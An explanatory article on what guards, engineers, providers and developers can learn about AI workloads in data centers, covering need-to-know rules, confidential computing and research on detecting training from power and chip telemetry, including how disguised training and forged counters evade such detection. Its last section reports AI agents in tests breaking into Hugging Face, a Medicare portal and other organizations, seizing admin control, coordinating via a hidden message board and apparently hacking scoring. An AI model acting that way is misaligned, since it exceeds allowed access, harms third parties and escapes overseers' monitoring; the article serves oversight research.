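# What workers at AI facilities can know about the systems they guard and maintain

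## Who works at an AI facility and what they are allowed to see

An AI data center is a building full of computers that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. The computers need uninterrupted electricity, cooling and network connections, as well as guards at the doors, engineers for the power and cooling plant, and technicians to repair machines and cables. Many of these workers are employed by a different company from the one whose model is on the computers, and some do not know which company that is. If a company broke a rule on AI, or one of its systems began to do something dangerous, these workers would be the people closest to the machines. Whether they could learn anything from being there depends on who employs them, who owns the machines and what exactly one wants to find out.

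The site staff are the guards, facility engineers and hardware technicians, whether the building's owner or a contractor pays them. The developer is the company that trains an AI model and decides how people may use it. The provider owns or runs the data center and rents out space or computing power. A tenant is a customer whose computations run in the provider's building or on its machines. Developers are often tenants. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for example, ran everything on Microsoft's cloud service Azure, according to a former engineer's memoir, *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info, 2025).

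### The people on site

In September 2026, Owen Tucker-Smith of The Wall Street Journal described the staff of a data center in Ashburn, Virginia, in a report that also ran in the Hindustan Times. The building belongs to Digital Realty, which has more than 300 data centers on six continents. Up to 120 people are there at a time. Digital Realty employs about 50 of them, and the others are contracted guards and people whom customers send to work there. That is very few for a building of a million square feet, and many of its rooms were empty on the day he describes.

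James Waddy, the lead engineer, walks 30,000 steps a day. He sniffs for burning equipment, feels tubes for cracks, checks the gallery where air conditioners push cold air into the halls, and goes up to the roof to inspect hundreds of condensers, which birds like to peck. On a good round he hears and smells nothing unusual. He has an associate degree in business and used to work in sales at a heating and cooling firm. An older colleague, who manages younger engineers, told the reporter he does not use much AI himself.

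The work is much the same in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Data centre ‘building doctor’* (2026) describes the work of Keith Fong, a mechanical engineer who leads one of the teams at a data center in Tai Seng. He started on 12-hour shifts. His department of 20 people inspects equipment across six floors, answers alarms, and keeps the halls at the humidity and temperature each customer needs, typically 18 to 27 degrees Celsius. The team postpones unnecessary maintenance during customers' critical periods. Fong stresses that he does not do IT support. Bad weather lengthens shifts. During a storm in January 2026, three to five technicians prepared to spend 48 hours inside a North Carolina facility and made a round every hour (Hurley, *How data center pros handle a snow day*, 2026).

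Guards control who gets that far. When Scripps News visited Digital Realty's Dallas site in February 2026, entry required passing through a single-file turnstile, several card readers and a biometric scan, and touching a server cage would set off an alarm throughout the building. Guards follow post orders, which are written instructions for each post on whom to admit, where to patrol and whom to call. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advertised for someone to write these orders for its campuses in the north-eastern United States. The advert, *Area Lead, Data Center Security Operations* (2026), describes a job with no direct reports. The guards work for vendors, which the area lead will grade on how well they cover their posts, and partner companies operate some of the sites. Robot dogs also patrol some perimeters, as Tangermann notes in *AI Data Center Security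 Guards Are Not Human* (2026).

Hardware technicians get closest to the computers. At Ashburn, Malcolm Mosely spent part of the reporter's visit inside a black cage full of yellow wires, checking a cable that links one customer's equipment to another's. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *年薪6.6万美元起，我在数据中心当“AI保姆”* (2026), describes the more delicate work of joining optical fibres. The core of a fibre is 8 or 9 thousandths of a millimetre across. The technician lines up two cores in a splicing machine at a thousandfold magnification and fuses the glass with an electric arc. A large room may hold thousands of these joints, and somebody has to test every one. The test shows that light gets through but gives no information about the data it carries.

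The cluster administrator need not be in the building. A cluster is a large group of computers that work as one, and the administrator runs the software that assigns jobs to machines, restarts failed ones and monitors telemetry, which is data on each machine's temperature, memory use, workload and the like. Administrators may work for the provider, for the tenant or for both at once, on different layers of the same system. The former OpenAI engineer describes some of the company's teams as "babysitting big runs", and says that keeping a large training run going looks like distributed systems engineering, with odd failures to track down.

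### Whose building, and whose machines

Some companies build data centers for their own use, as Google often does, while others rent. Marx (2026) explains in *What's It Like Inside a Data Center?* that Digital Realty builds entire facilities and leases them to single companies, including the big cloud providers. It also offers colocation, in which it runs the building and many customers install their own servers in racks (tall metal frames that hold stacks of servers). Fong's employer rents out space, power and cooling in this way, and its customers own the IT equipment. A cloud provider owns the computers as well and rents out computing power, so its customers may never see a machine.

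Several of these arrangements can apply at once. A developer can rent computing power from a cloud company, which leases its building from a data-center company, which hires its guards from a security firm. Three contracts then separate the guards from the people who train the model, and each gives the next firm only the information needed for its part. Most of this separation disappears when one developer owns and uses the building alone. Guards there know whose machines they are protecting, even if a vendor pays them.

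### Four questions

A workload is a computing job that runs on a set of machines. Training is a workload that builds or changes a model. The machines work through large amounts of data, or many attempts at a task, and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce answers or actions, as when someone types a question into a chatbot. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It can run during inference, to do work for a customer, or during training, to practise.

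A person who wonders what goes on in a data center could be wondering about any of four things:

1. Is the equipment running, and who comes and goes?
2. What kind of computation is it?
3. Whose is it, and what is it for?
4. How does the AI system behave, and is it dangerous?

The questions run roughly from the outside inwards, but answering one does not answer the next. A worker can know that a rack is training a model (question 2) without knowing who ordered the training. A worker can also know the customer's name and stated purpose (question 3) and still know nothing about how the model acts, which sometimes surprises even the customer. Site staff deal with question 1 in their daily work and can answer it better than anyone, but most fears about AI systems concern question 4.

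Site staff can answer a small part of question 2 with their own senses. Fong puts the power demand of an AI server rack at about 20 kilowatts, against 2 or 3 for a conventional one, so anyone who has to cool an AI rack can tell that it isn't an email server. Telling whether the machines are doing a training run is harder and requires instruments. Three further barriers keep site staff from the answers: the need-to-know rule, tenancy and encryption.

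### The need-to-know rule

Under the need-to-know rule, which comes from military and intelligence work, people receive only the information their task requires. Seniority and good character do not change this. A facility engineer needs to know the temperature range, the power limit and the dates on which a customer wants no maintenance. The engineer can do the job without knowing why those dates matter, so the customer does not need to explain them.

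AI developers also apply the need-to-know rule to their own researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the practice on the Dwarkesh Podcast at the time of Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic had found ways to make training more efficient, which it called compute multipliers, and it told each one only to the people who needed it. As a result, very few employees could leak all of the secrets, though more could leak a single one. Amodei compared this to the way intelligence services work.

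OpenAI's version is called tenting. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* (2025) reports that only staff formally "read in" to a project may open its files or discuss it. During work on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees outside the tent could not even join conversations about it in the shared office. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI later refined the approach. Meta put its TBD Lab, a small group of highly paid AI researchers, behind doors that need a special badge and left their names off the internal organization chart, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's Elite AI Unit Sparks Tension With Old Guard*.

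The evidence is mixed on how much workers at these companies can see of each other's projects. The former OpenAI engineer could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, yet he also describes one giant shared store of code. Reuters reported on that store in November 2026, in a story NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Five people told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The code's size and complexity may once have deterred snoopers, but AI agents can now search through that much material. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves.

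Software engineers can sometimes see more than the rule allows. Guards and cooling engineers rarely can, because they have no login to the code, so a careless permission inside OpenAI's software doesn't give them access.

Developers guard the designs of their models most closely because competitors could copy them, and the same secrecy can cover knowledge about how the models behave. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, "employee-like access" to its systems, but told employees not to discuss model architectures with them. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reports both this agreement and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI says the researchers broke its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's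 call for independent reviews* (2026), a person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators says that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

The rule therefore lets site staff know the answer to question 1, because they could not work without it. It does not let them know the purpose of the computation or how the system behaves, and they know what kind of computation is running only as far as they can infer it from the hardware. The rule restricts the developer's own staff far less, though even someone whose whole job is to answer question 4 may be given redacted material.

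### Tenancy

The second barrier would exist even without AI secrecy, because a landlord has no legitimate reason to look into a customer's servers. At Ashburn, companies keep their servers in leased cabinets and cages, which have no names or logos because competitors operate side by side. Engineers can walk past them for years without learning which cage belongs to whom. Digital Realty's customers include Oracle, Meta and IBM, so somebody in its offices presumably knows which cages are theirs, but the workers on the floor are given only cage numbers.

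In colocation, the tenant owns the machines. The provider can cut the power or refuse entry, but it normally has no account on the machines. A cloud provider owns the machines and could do more, so contracts limit its access, as locked cages do in colocation. Cloud agreements commonly commit the provider to stay out of customer content except where it must enter to run the service or obey a legal order. The company's access rules extend that commitment to its administrators.

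Two routine practices give site staff some knowledge of customers' systems. Fong's team offers "remote hands", the trade's term for having site staff check a machine or trace a fault for a customer who is far away. The technician handles the equipment directly and sees its make and configuration, but the customer chooses the machine and the task. Staff also learn about customers' plans through scheduling. The manager of the North Carolina team told Hurley that his staff find out which customers plan major IT changes, so that they can talk them out of making those changes during a blizzard. The staff must therefore know who these customers are and roughly when the changes will happen.

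Tenancy therefore prevents the provider's workers from answering the half of question 3 that concerns purpose. The people on the floor often don't know who the customer is either, though the provider's sales and billing staff do. No one at the provider can answer question 4 without some outward sign, such as a complaint from a victim. The provider can still learn something about the kind of computation, because it supplies the electricity and, in a cloud, the machines. When a developer owns its building, tenancy is no longer a barrier but the need-to-know rule still applies, so its guards can name the company but can say nothing about its models.

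### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption protects a tenant's data better than a promise not to look, because it makes the data unreadable to anyone without the key. Tenants have long encrypted data on drives and data travelling through cables, so a technician who carries off a failed drive or clips an instrument onto a fibre cannot read the data. Data in working memory used to be left unencrypted, because an ordinary processor needs it in readable form while it computes. Whoever controls the machine's underlying software, which in a cloud means the provider's administrators, could therefore in principle copy a tenant's files, its users' questions or its model weights.

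Confidential computing narrows that gap by protecting data during processing. The details vary by manufacturer, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. The processor walls off a region of memory and encrypts what lies in it with a key that stays inside the chip. Some AI chips offer a counterpart, which blocks outside access to their own memory and encrypts the data that travels to them.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software that starts in the protected region and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. Engineers call this attestation.
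3. The tenant, from wherever it is, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it meant to run. If they match, it releases the key to its data or its model.
4. The chip decrypts the material inside the protected region, does the work there and encrypts the results before they leave.

The provider's administrator can still stop the job or switch off the machine, but cannot read the job's data. Researchers have defeated some versions of this protection by wiring small devices between a processor and its memory. This matters for site staff because the attack requires physical access to the server. It also takes skill, and does not happen by accident during routine work such as changing a fan.

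Confidential computing changes almost nothing for guards and technicians, because they could not read the memory anyway. It stops the provider's administrators from seeing the content of a job, and therefore the system's behavior. They can still see the account name, the number of machines, the hours, the power draw and the volume of traffic, so they can still answer question 1 and part of question 2. The tenant holds the keys and loses no access. A developer that is not the tenant can lose access, however. If a hospital runs a developer's model inside its own protected region, the developer cannot read the conversations, and question 4 is left to the hospital, which may have nobody able to answer it.

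### One rack, five people

Suppose a cloud provider rents several dozen racks of AI servers to a developer, who is training an agent to find security flaws in software. At two in the morning, during a practice task, the agent begins to probe computers outside the exercise. A network card in one of the racks has also failed, for reasons unrelated to the agent.

The guard knows that the cage is locked and that a technician badged in at 1:40 with a valid work order. The guard also knows that nobody else has entered since midnight. If the developer's employees had visited, the visitor list would show their company's name. The camera over the aisle shows a rack's lights blinking, as it did yesterday.

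The technician's ticket gives a rack position, a serial number and a part to replace, but not what the servers are being used for. The model number and the heat from the back make it clear that they are AI servers, and the rack draws roughly Fong's 20 kilowatts. The technician swaps the card, waits for the link light and closes the ticket.

The provider's administrator, who works in another city, sees more. One account has reserved all these machines for nine days, and they are busy almost without pause and exchange a great deal of data. The administrator can reasonably guess that this is a large training job, and knows the name on the account and perhaps one line from the contract about the intended use. Network records may also show some traffic to unexpected addresses, if anyone has set up an alert for it, but the administrator cannot see the content of any of this data.

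The tenant's engineer, who works for the developer, knows that the job is a training run, which model it trains and what task the agent practises. This engineer sees the job stall when the network card fails and recover after the repair. The agent's score rises overnight on the dashboard, either because the agent has learned the task or because it has found a way to score well without doing it. The engineer would have to open the records of individual attempts to tell which, but at two in the morning is busy with the network card.

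The safety researcher reads those records, which contain the commands the agent issued and, for many current models, a scratchpad of written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers used such scratchpads to investigate how hundreds of its agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In the example, the researcher can find the probing and judge how serious it is, but only when somebody looks, which may be days later. A run of this size also leaves far more text than a person can read.

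| | 1. Is it running, and who comes and goes? | 2. What kind of computation? | 3. Whose, and what for? | 4. How does it behave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | People and doors: yes. Machines: hardly | No | Sometimes a company name | No |
| Facility engineer | Power and cooling: yes | AI or ordinary, from the power per rack | Sometimes a company name | No |
| Hardware technician | Yes, for the machine under repair | AI or ordinary, from the equipment | Sometimes the owner, seldom the purpose | No |
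| Provider's administrator | Machines: yes | Often a fair guess | The account, and the purpose as the tenant states it | Only outward signs |
| Tenant's engineer | Own machines: yes. Building: no | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Developer's safety researcher | Rarely, and rarely needs to | Yes | Usually | Better than anyone else, from records and tests |

The last column is empty for all three kinds of site staff, whoever owns the building. The second column is less certain, because its entries for site staff are based on what people can see and hear and on one power meter per rack. More detailed measurements of the same electricity contain more information than a person can pick up on a round.

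## What power draw and hardware readings reveal about a computation

Companies that rent out computers record how many machines each customer uses and for how long so that they can bill for them, and they monitor power and network traffic to notice when something breaks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that providers could use these records to work out a workload's type and size without looking at the customer's code or data. At the time, a US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, and the paper proposed that providers help check that they did. The government rescinded the order in January 2025, but researchers still tested in 2026 how far the technical claim holds, including against people who try to hide what their machines are doing.

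### What a bill can show

Heim and colleagues found that providers already collected customers' names and payment details, the hardware each customer rented, hours of use, power consumption and traffic between machines. Some also recorded how busy each chip's cores and memory were. Providers did not normally collect code, training data or training settings.

A provider can calculate the maximum size of a customer's job without any readings from the machines. A customer who rents 10,000 chips for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours. The customer may use them for one long training run, hundreds of short ones or answering users' questions, but no single job can use more than the total.

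Identifying the type of computation takes more guesswork. In 2024, a customer who wanted tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network was probably planning to train a large model. Readings from the machines could strengthen that guess. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, send data between them in recognizable patterns, and exchange little data with the internet.

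Heim and colleagues drew on six interviews with providers and on earlier experiments with classifiers, which are programs trained on examples with known answers to sort new ones into categories. On one set of recordings, classifiers reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart. Heim and colleagues did not assume that classifiers would do as well in a working data center, because the experimenters had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs are more varied. An error rate of 5% may also be far too high if an error means a false report to a regulator.

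### Why training shows in the power draw

Most AI computation runs on GPUs, chips that do a great many simple calculations at once. A large training run spreads the work over thousands of them, and they repeat a short cycle:

1. Each GPU runs its share of the data through the model to get an output. Engineers call this the forward pass.
2. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each internal number should change to improve the output. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.
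3. The GPUs exchange their results, and the fast ones wait for the slowest.
4. The optimizer, the part of the program that changes the model, updates the internal numbers, and the cycle starts again.

GPUs draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange data. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put one cycle of calculation and exchange at about a second. Calculation takes up 55–80% of the cycle, and power drops by roughly 30% for the rest. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the same pattern in real recordings of eight servers training Llama-70B, an open model from Meta. The power of all eight drops at regular intervals.

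One GPU's power swings are too small to matter to a building, but during training all the GPUs swing together. If 10,000 GPUs each go up and down by 200 watts in step, the building's demand moves by 2 megawatts. If they varied independently, the swings would mostly cancel and the total would typically vary by about 20 kilowatts, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of their number. This cancelling keeps demand steady in ordinary cloud data centers, which run millions of small jobs that start at different moments, as *EasyRider* (2026) explains. Their power use changes slowly, over minutes or hours.

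According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a sudden change in a training cluster's power draw reaches the building's power distribution units, the substation and the grid connection, and an official responsible for grid reliability in Texas has compared the effect to that of steel mills. The US Department of Energy warns that these swings could interfere with equipment at nearby power plants.

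Accounts differ on how large and how fast the swings are. *EasyRider* reports that large clusters shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. NASPI (2026), a group that works on power-grid measurement, puts the slower swings at between one a second and one every ten seconds. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a spike in power during the exchange of data, where the others describe a dip. These accounts may all be true of different clusters, since the cycle depends on the model, the hardware and the network, so nobody can check a building's power draw against a standard signature of training.

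Inference has no such shared rhythm. Its power draw rises and falls irregularly because requests arrive when users send them and nobody knows in advance how much computation an answer will take. Inference also runs only forward passes, without the backward pass and update that change a chip's power draw during training, even when the chip works alone.

### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured this difference on one NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU. They clamped a probe around the GPU's power cables and made five-second recordings at about ten million readings a second. The probe picks up the current's magnetic field, so it needs no software on the machine and no cooperation from the machine's operator. Confidential computing hides a job's data from the provider but does not hide the current the job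 draws.

Of the 930 recordings, 510 were of training and 170 of inference, using seventeen open language models. The other 250 were of non-AI work, such as sorting numbers, or of an idle GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp computed 30 features for each recording, most of which describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations. They then used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each recording as training, inference or neither. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from the data it learned from. Always answering "training" would have been right 54.8% of the time.

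The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits the chip during this step, so it calculates less and draws less power. The probe's extreme speed mattered little, since the classifier was still right about 95% of the time with 38,000 readings a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise. They fitted the classifier to three kinds and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each kind in turn. For three of the four kinds, it detected at least 99% of the training. For the other, it detected 48–88%, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%.

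These are real measurements, but of one chip running one job at a time in a loop. The inference recordings cover only the processing of a prompt, not the writing of an answer, which is much of what a chatbot does. Someone also has to fit the probe inside the server. A hardware technician could reach the cable but isn't permitted to attach anything to it, and a tenant that found an unexplained clamp in its cage would reasonably suspect spying.

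### The chip's own counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected training without a probe. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and the data going in and out. They collected these once a second from nine GPU models, over 1,404 runs totaling about 117 GPU-hours. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A random forest distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

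How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common training is. The classifier missed about 1% of the training and raised a false alarm on about 3% of everything else. If a provider checks 1,000 jobs and ten of them are training, the classifier would probably catch all ten but also flag about 30 others, so three in four alarms would be false. In a facility that runs mostly training, very few alarms would be false.

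The classifier would do much worse with a single snapshot. Rahman and Tajdari took 286 configurations of inference and similar work, chosen to be hard to tell from training, and worked out how much computation each does per unit of data fetched from memory. On this measure, 101 of them (35%) fell within the range of training. Training differs from this other work in how the readings change over time, so the classifier analyzes windows of several seconds for trends and repetitions.

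The classifier's accuracy averaged 92.2% on kinds of disguise that were new to it, and ranged from 43 to 87% on the hardest cases. It stayed at 99.6% or above when several GPUs trained together, which is encouraging because no leading model is trained on a single chip. But the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, and big training runs use thousands.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the machine can also reset, forge or suppress the counters. They instead send the chip test problems and time the answers, which indicates how busy the chip is. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method works only if someone protects the readings from tampering. They did compare the counters with an outside instrument, a household smart plug on a desktop computer, and the two power readings rose and fell together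 during ordinary jobs (a correlation of about 0.9).

Even when nobody is lying, whether site staff can see the readings depends on who controls the machine. In colocation, the provider's employees see them only if the tenant shares them, whereas a cloud provider's administrators can collect them themselves.

Both teams tested fairly traditional training, in which the model works through stored data. When an agent practises a task instead, the GPUs spend much of their time generating its attempts, which is the same kind of computation as inference. Neither team included such a run among its ordinary training jobs, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would recognize one.

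### A meter for the whole building

A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe in every server. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what such a meter could detect. Because companies do not share measurements of whole facilities, Kimpson and colleagues simulated both the building's power and the meter. They took the training part of the simulation from Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements. They wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real data.

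In a simulated building, training produces a beat of about one cycle a second. The beat wanders, because an overheating chip or a congested network link slows down the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a wandering tone through noise. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then picks one frequency per piece, so that the choices form a path, and gives the path a score:

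score = (sum of the contrasts − number of steps the path moves) ÷ number of pieces

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power at the chosen frequency to the median power in that piece. One step is a shift of a sixteenth of a cycle per second. Noise also produces strong frequencies, but they differ from piece to piece, so a path that follows them loses points for moving. The program reports training if the best path scores above roughly 0.91. A path that never moves reaches that score when the power at its frequency is typically about two and a half times the median. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73.

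With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and with averages over a full second, to 32%. Averaging over a full second hides a cycle that lasts one second, because every reading then covers one high phase and one low phase, so all the readings are the same.

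Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising training, and the method detected nearly all the training under most of them. In the hardest case, it detected only 27% of five-minute stretches of training, but over a full day it detected 87% of the runs.

Servers that process a long list of requests in batches may draw power in a regular rhythm, as training does. Kimpson and colleagues also measured a cycle of two or three seconds on a real GPU that came from the chip's own power management. An incident on the US grid shows how hard it is to interpret such a signal from outside. The utility Dominion noticed an oscillation of almost 15 cycles a second, lasting about two hours, in an area with many data centers. It was too fast for the simulated detector to mistake for training. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that backup-power units caused it.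 The outside observers had excellent instruments, but the confirmation came from the facility's owner, who had the equipment.

Some training clusters show no regular pulses in their power draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how engineers used software to even out the power draw of a large training cluster because they worried that the swings would damage equipment or upset the grid. The training pulses disappeared completely. The engineers weren't trying to hide anything, but a meter on the building would not have detected the run.

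Chaudhary and colleagues studied power draw further from the hardware, at substations that supply several data centers. They also used a simulation, in this case of a grid with three AI sites. Readings come once a second, too slow to show a one-second cycle, but the method looks for episodes of 10–30 seconds in which one training job moves the load at several sites together. It calculates how much of the variation at the substations a single common pattern can explain. With three substations, that share is one third if their loads are unrelated and one if they move in perfect step. Ordinary control-room alarms miss such an episode because they compare each substation only with its own limit, so the operator has all the readings on screen but no way to see that they are related.

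### A power dashboard is not a classifier

How much a facility engineer could learn from a power dashboard depends first on how often the readings arrive. At one reading an hour, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training looks like a large, steady industrial load that runs close to full power for days or months. The number of readings and where they are taken also matter, since nine readings from a chip contain more information than one reading from a building.

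| Readings | Taken from | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | Power of a facility | Training looks like a steady factory | Review: *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* |
| One a second | Power of a facility | Finds a third of training runs | Modeled: Kimpson and colleagues |
| Two or more a second | Power of a facility | Finds at least 96% of training runs | Modeled: Kimpson and colleagues |
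| One a second | Nine counters on each chip | 98.2% accuracy | Measured: Rahman and Tajdari |
| 38,000 a second | Current into one chip | About 95% accuracy | Measured: Gargiulo and Kulp |

A slow dashboard can still be useful. An engineer who sees a hall run near full power for nine days may well suspect training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier study of cloud data centers that gives this guess some support. At its peaks, training came within about 3% of the maximum power, while inference left about 21% unused. But a popular chatbot can also keep a hall busy, and the engineer cannot rule that out from a steady power reading.

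Faster readings would not be enough without labels that identify the kind of job behind each recording. The researchers had labels because they started or simulated every job themselves. An engineer who watched the same curves for years might get better at recognizing training runs if someone said afterwards which curves came from them, but under the need-to-know rule nobody does. A customer's request to postpone maintenance for three weeks is about the closest thing to a label that plant staff receive, and it could mean a training run or heavy Christmas shopping traffic.

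The classifier is probably the easiest part to get. Rahman and Tajdari tried a much simpler method, a weighted sum of 166 features, and it was still right 89.8% of the time. But a program had calculated those features for every window of readings, and no one can do that by eye.

Grid companies' rules may lead facility engineers to install better meters. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company, a US utility, now limits how much a facility's power draw may swing at the grid connection. The limit is 10 megawatts for swings that repeat between once every ten seconds and five times a second. To check that they comply, engineers need a meter fast enough to detect the regular power swings of a training run. But if they smooth the load to stay under the limit, the meter may no longer detect those swings.

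None of these studies tested whether a technician watching a dashboard or a guard standing in a data hall could tell what the machines were computing, so one can only infer this from how the signals behave. A guard would have very little evidence. Metal and coolant take much longer than a second to warm up, so rapid swings in power draw even out before the heat reaches the aisle. The guard might conceivably hear a rhythm in the machines' hum, but it could come from training, a batch of requests or a chip's power management, and the guard would have no recordings to compare it with.

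### Type and purpose

Even the best of these instruments shows only what kind of computation is running (question 2). The passes and updates follow the same cycle whether a model is learning to summarize court rulings or to write malware. Rahman and Tajdari see this as an advantage, because a customer can let a provider monitor the counters without revealing its model or data. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that a provider would need access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

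Heim and colleagues note that new abilities, and the risks that come with them, tend to appear first in models trained with a great deal of computing power. A regulator who learns of an unusually large training run therefore has reason to ask questions, but the run's size doesn't show how the model behaves.

Hardware can leak more than the type of a job. Gargiulo and Kulp mention attacks in which researchers recovered a model's structure, and even users' text, from similar signals. Such attacks are specialist work aimed at stealing secrets, and site staff could not carry them out by watching a meter. The meter would most likely show nothing unusual when the agent begins to probe outside computers at two in the morning, because the GPUs would be doing the same sort of work as before.

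## How developers and cloud providers learned what ran on their own machines

Site staff cannot tell how an AI system behaves, and its developer may also find out late, despite having the model, the records of what it did, and researchers whose job is to read those records. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both learned late that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during internal tests. Anthropic's earliest case was about three months old by then. Microsoft had been in a similar position in 2025, when a newspaper reported what an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping on its servers.

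### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but between July 11 and 13, hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the first warnings came around May 26, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other, and saw agents going online without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious traffic. Responders traced it to the tests and the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop.

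Late on July 4, the agents overloaded and brought down an internal service that supplied them with software. Staff restoring it found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took the service offline, closed the gaps they had found and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were online again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

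Fixing a crashed service is the job of whoever keeps the equipment running (question 1). In this case, the crash led to evidence about how the agents behaved (question 4), because the people repairing the service had the access and skill to investigate why it had crashed. A hardware technician sent to the same machine would have found nothing wrong with it.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself, when the language models it uses to sort through security alerts flagged a pattern in them. The company cut off the attackers on July 13, according to the blogger Dubach, and disclosed the attack three days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run from start to finish by AI agents, which the company had reconstructed from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model the agents used, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

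OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. On July 17 it contacted the company to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later OpenAI's security tool raised another alarm, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders investigating the attack found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its break-in. On July 20 the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out.

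Until July 20, Hugging Face knew in detail how the agents had behaved but not whose they were. OpenAI did not know that the agents running on its machines had attacked anyone, though it knew whose they were. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the attack if the agents had left its own systems alone.

Even the alarm that worked did not stop the tests right away. It went off at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

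Most of these dates come from OpenAI alone. Hugging Face's disclosure confirms the part about its own systems. METR investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation, but the terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and handling of the incident. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The dates are also unflattering to OpenAI, which concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

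### Other break-ins, found by looking back

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began reading transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and stopped all of the tests that day, after finding signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes the company's post, reports that six of 141,006 test runs were involved and that four of the six hit the same organization. The earliest dated from April.

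Anthropic sent notices to the three organizations on July 27. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that the two it reached had not noticed anything. In one incident a model got into a database of real records, and in another a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour.

OpenAI also searched its past runs, on a much larger scale. During an internal test in June, it had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled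 in parliament in November:

- The break-in took place between about four and five in the morning on June 19, Australian time.
- OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
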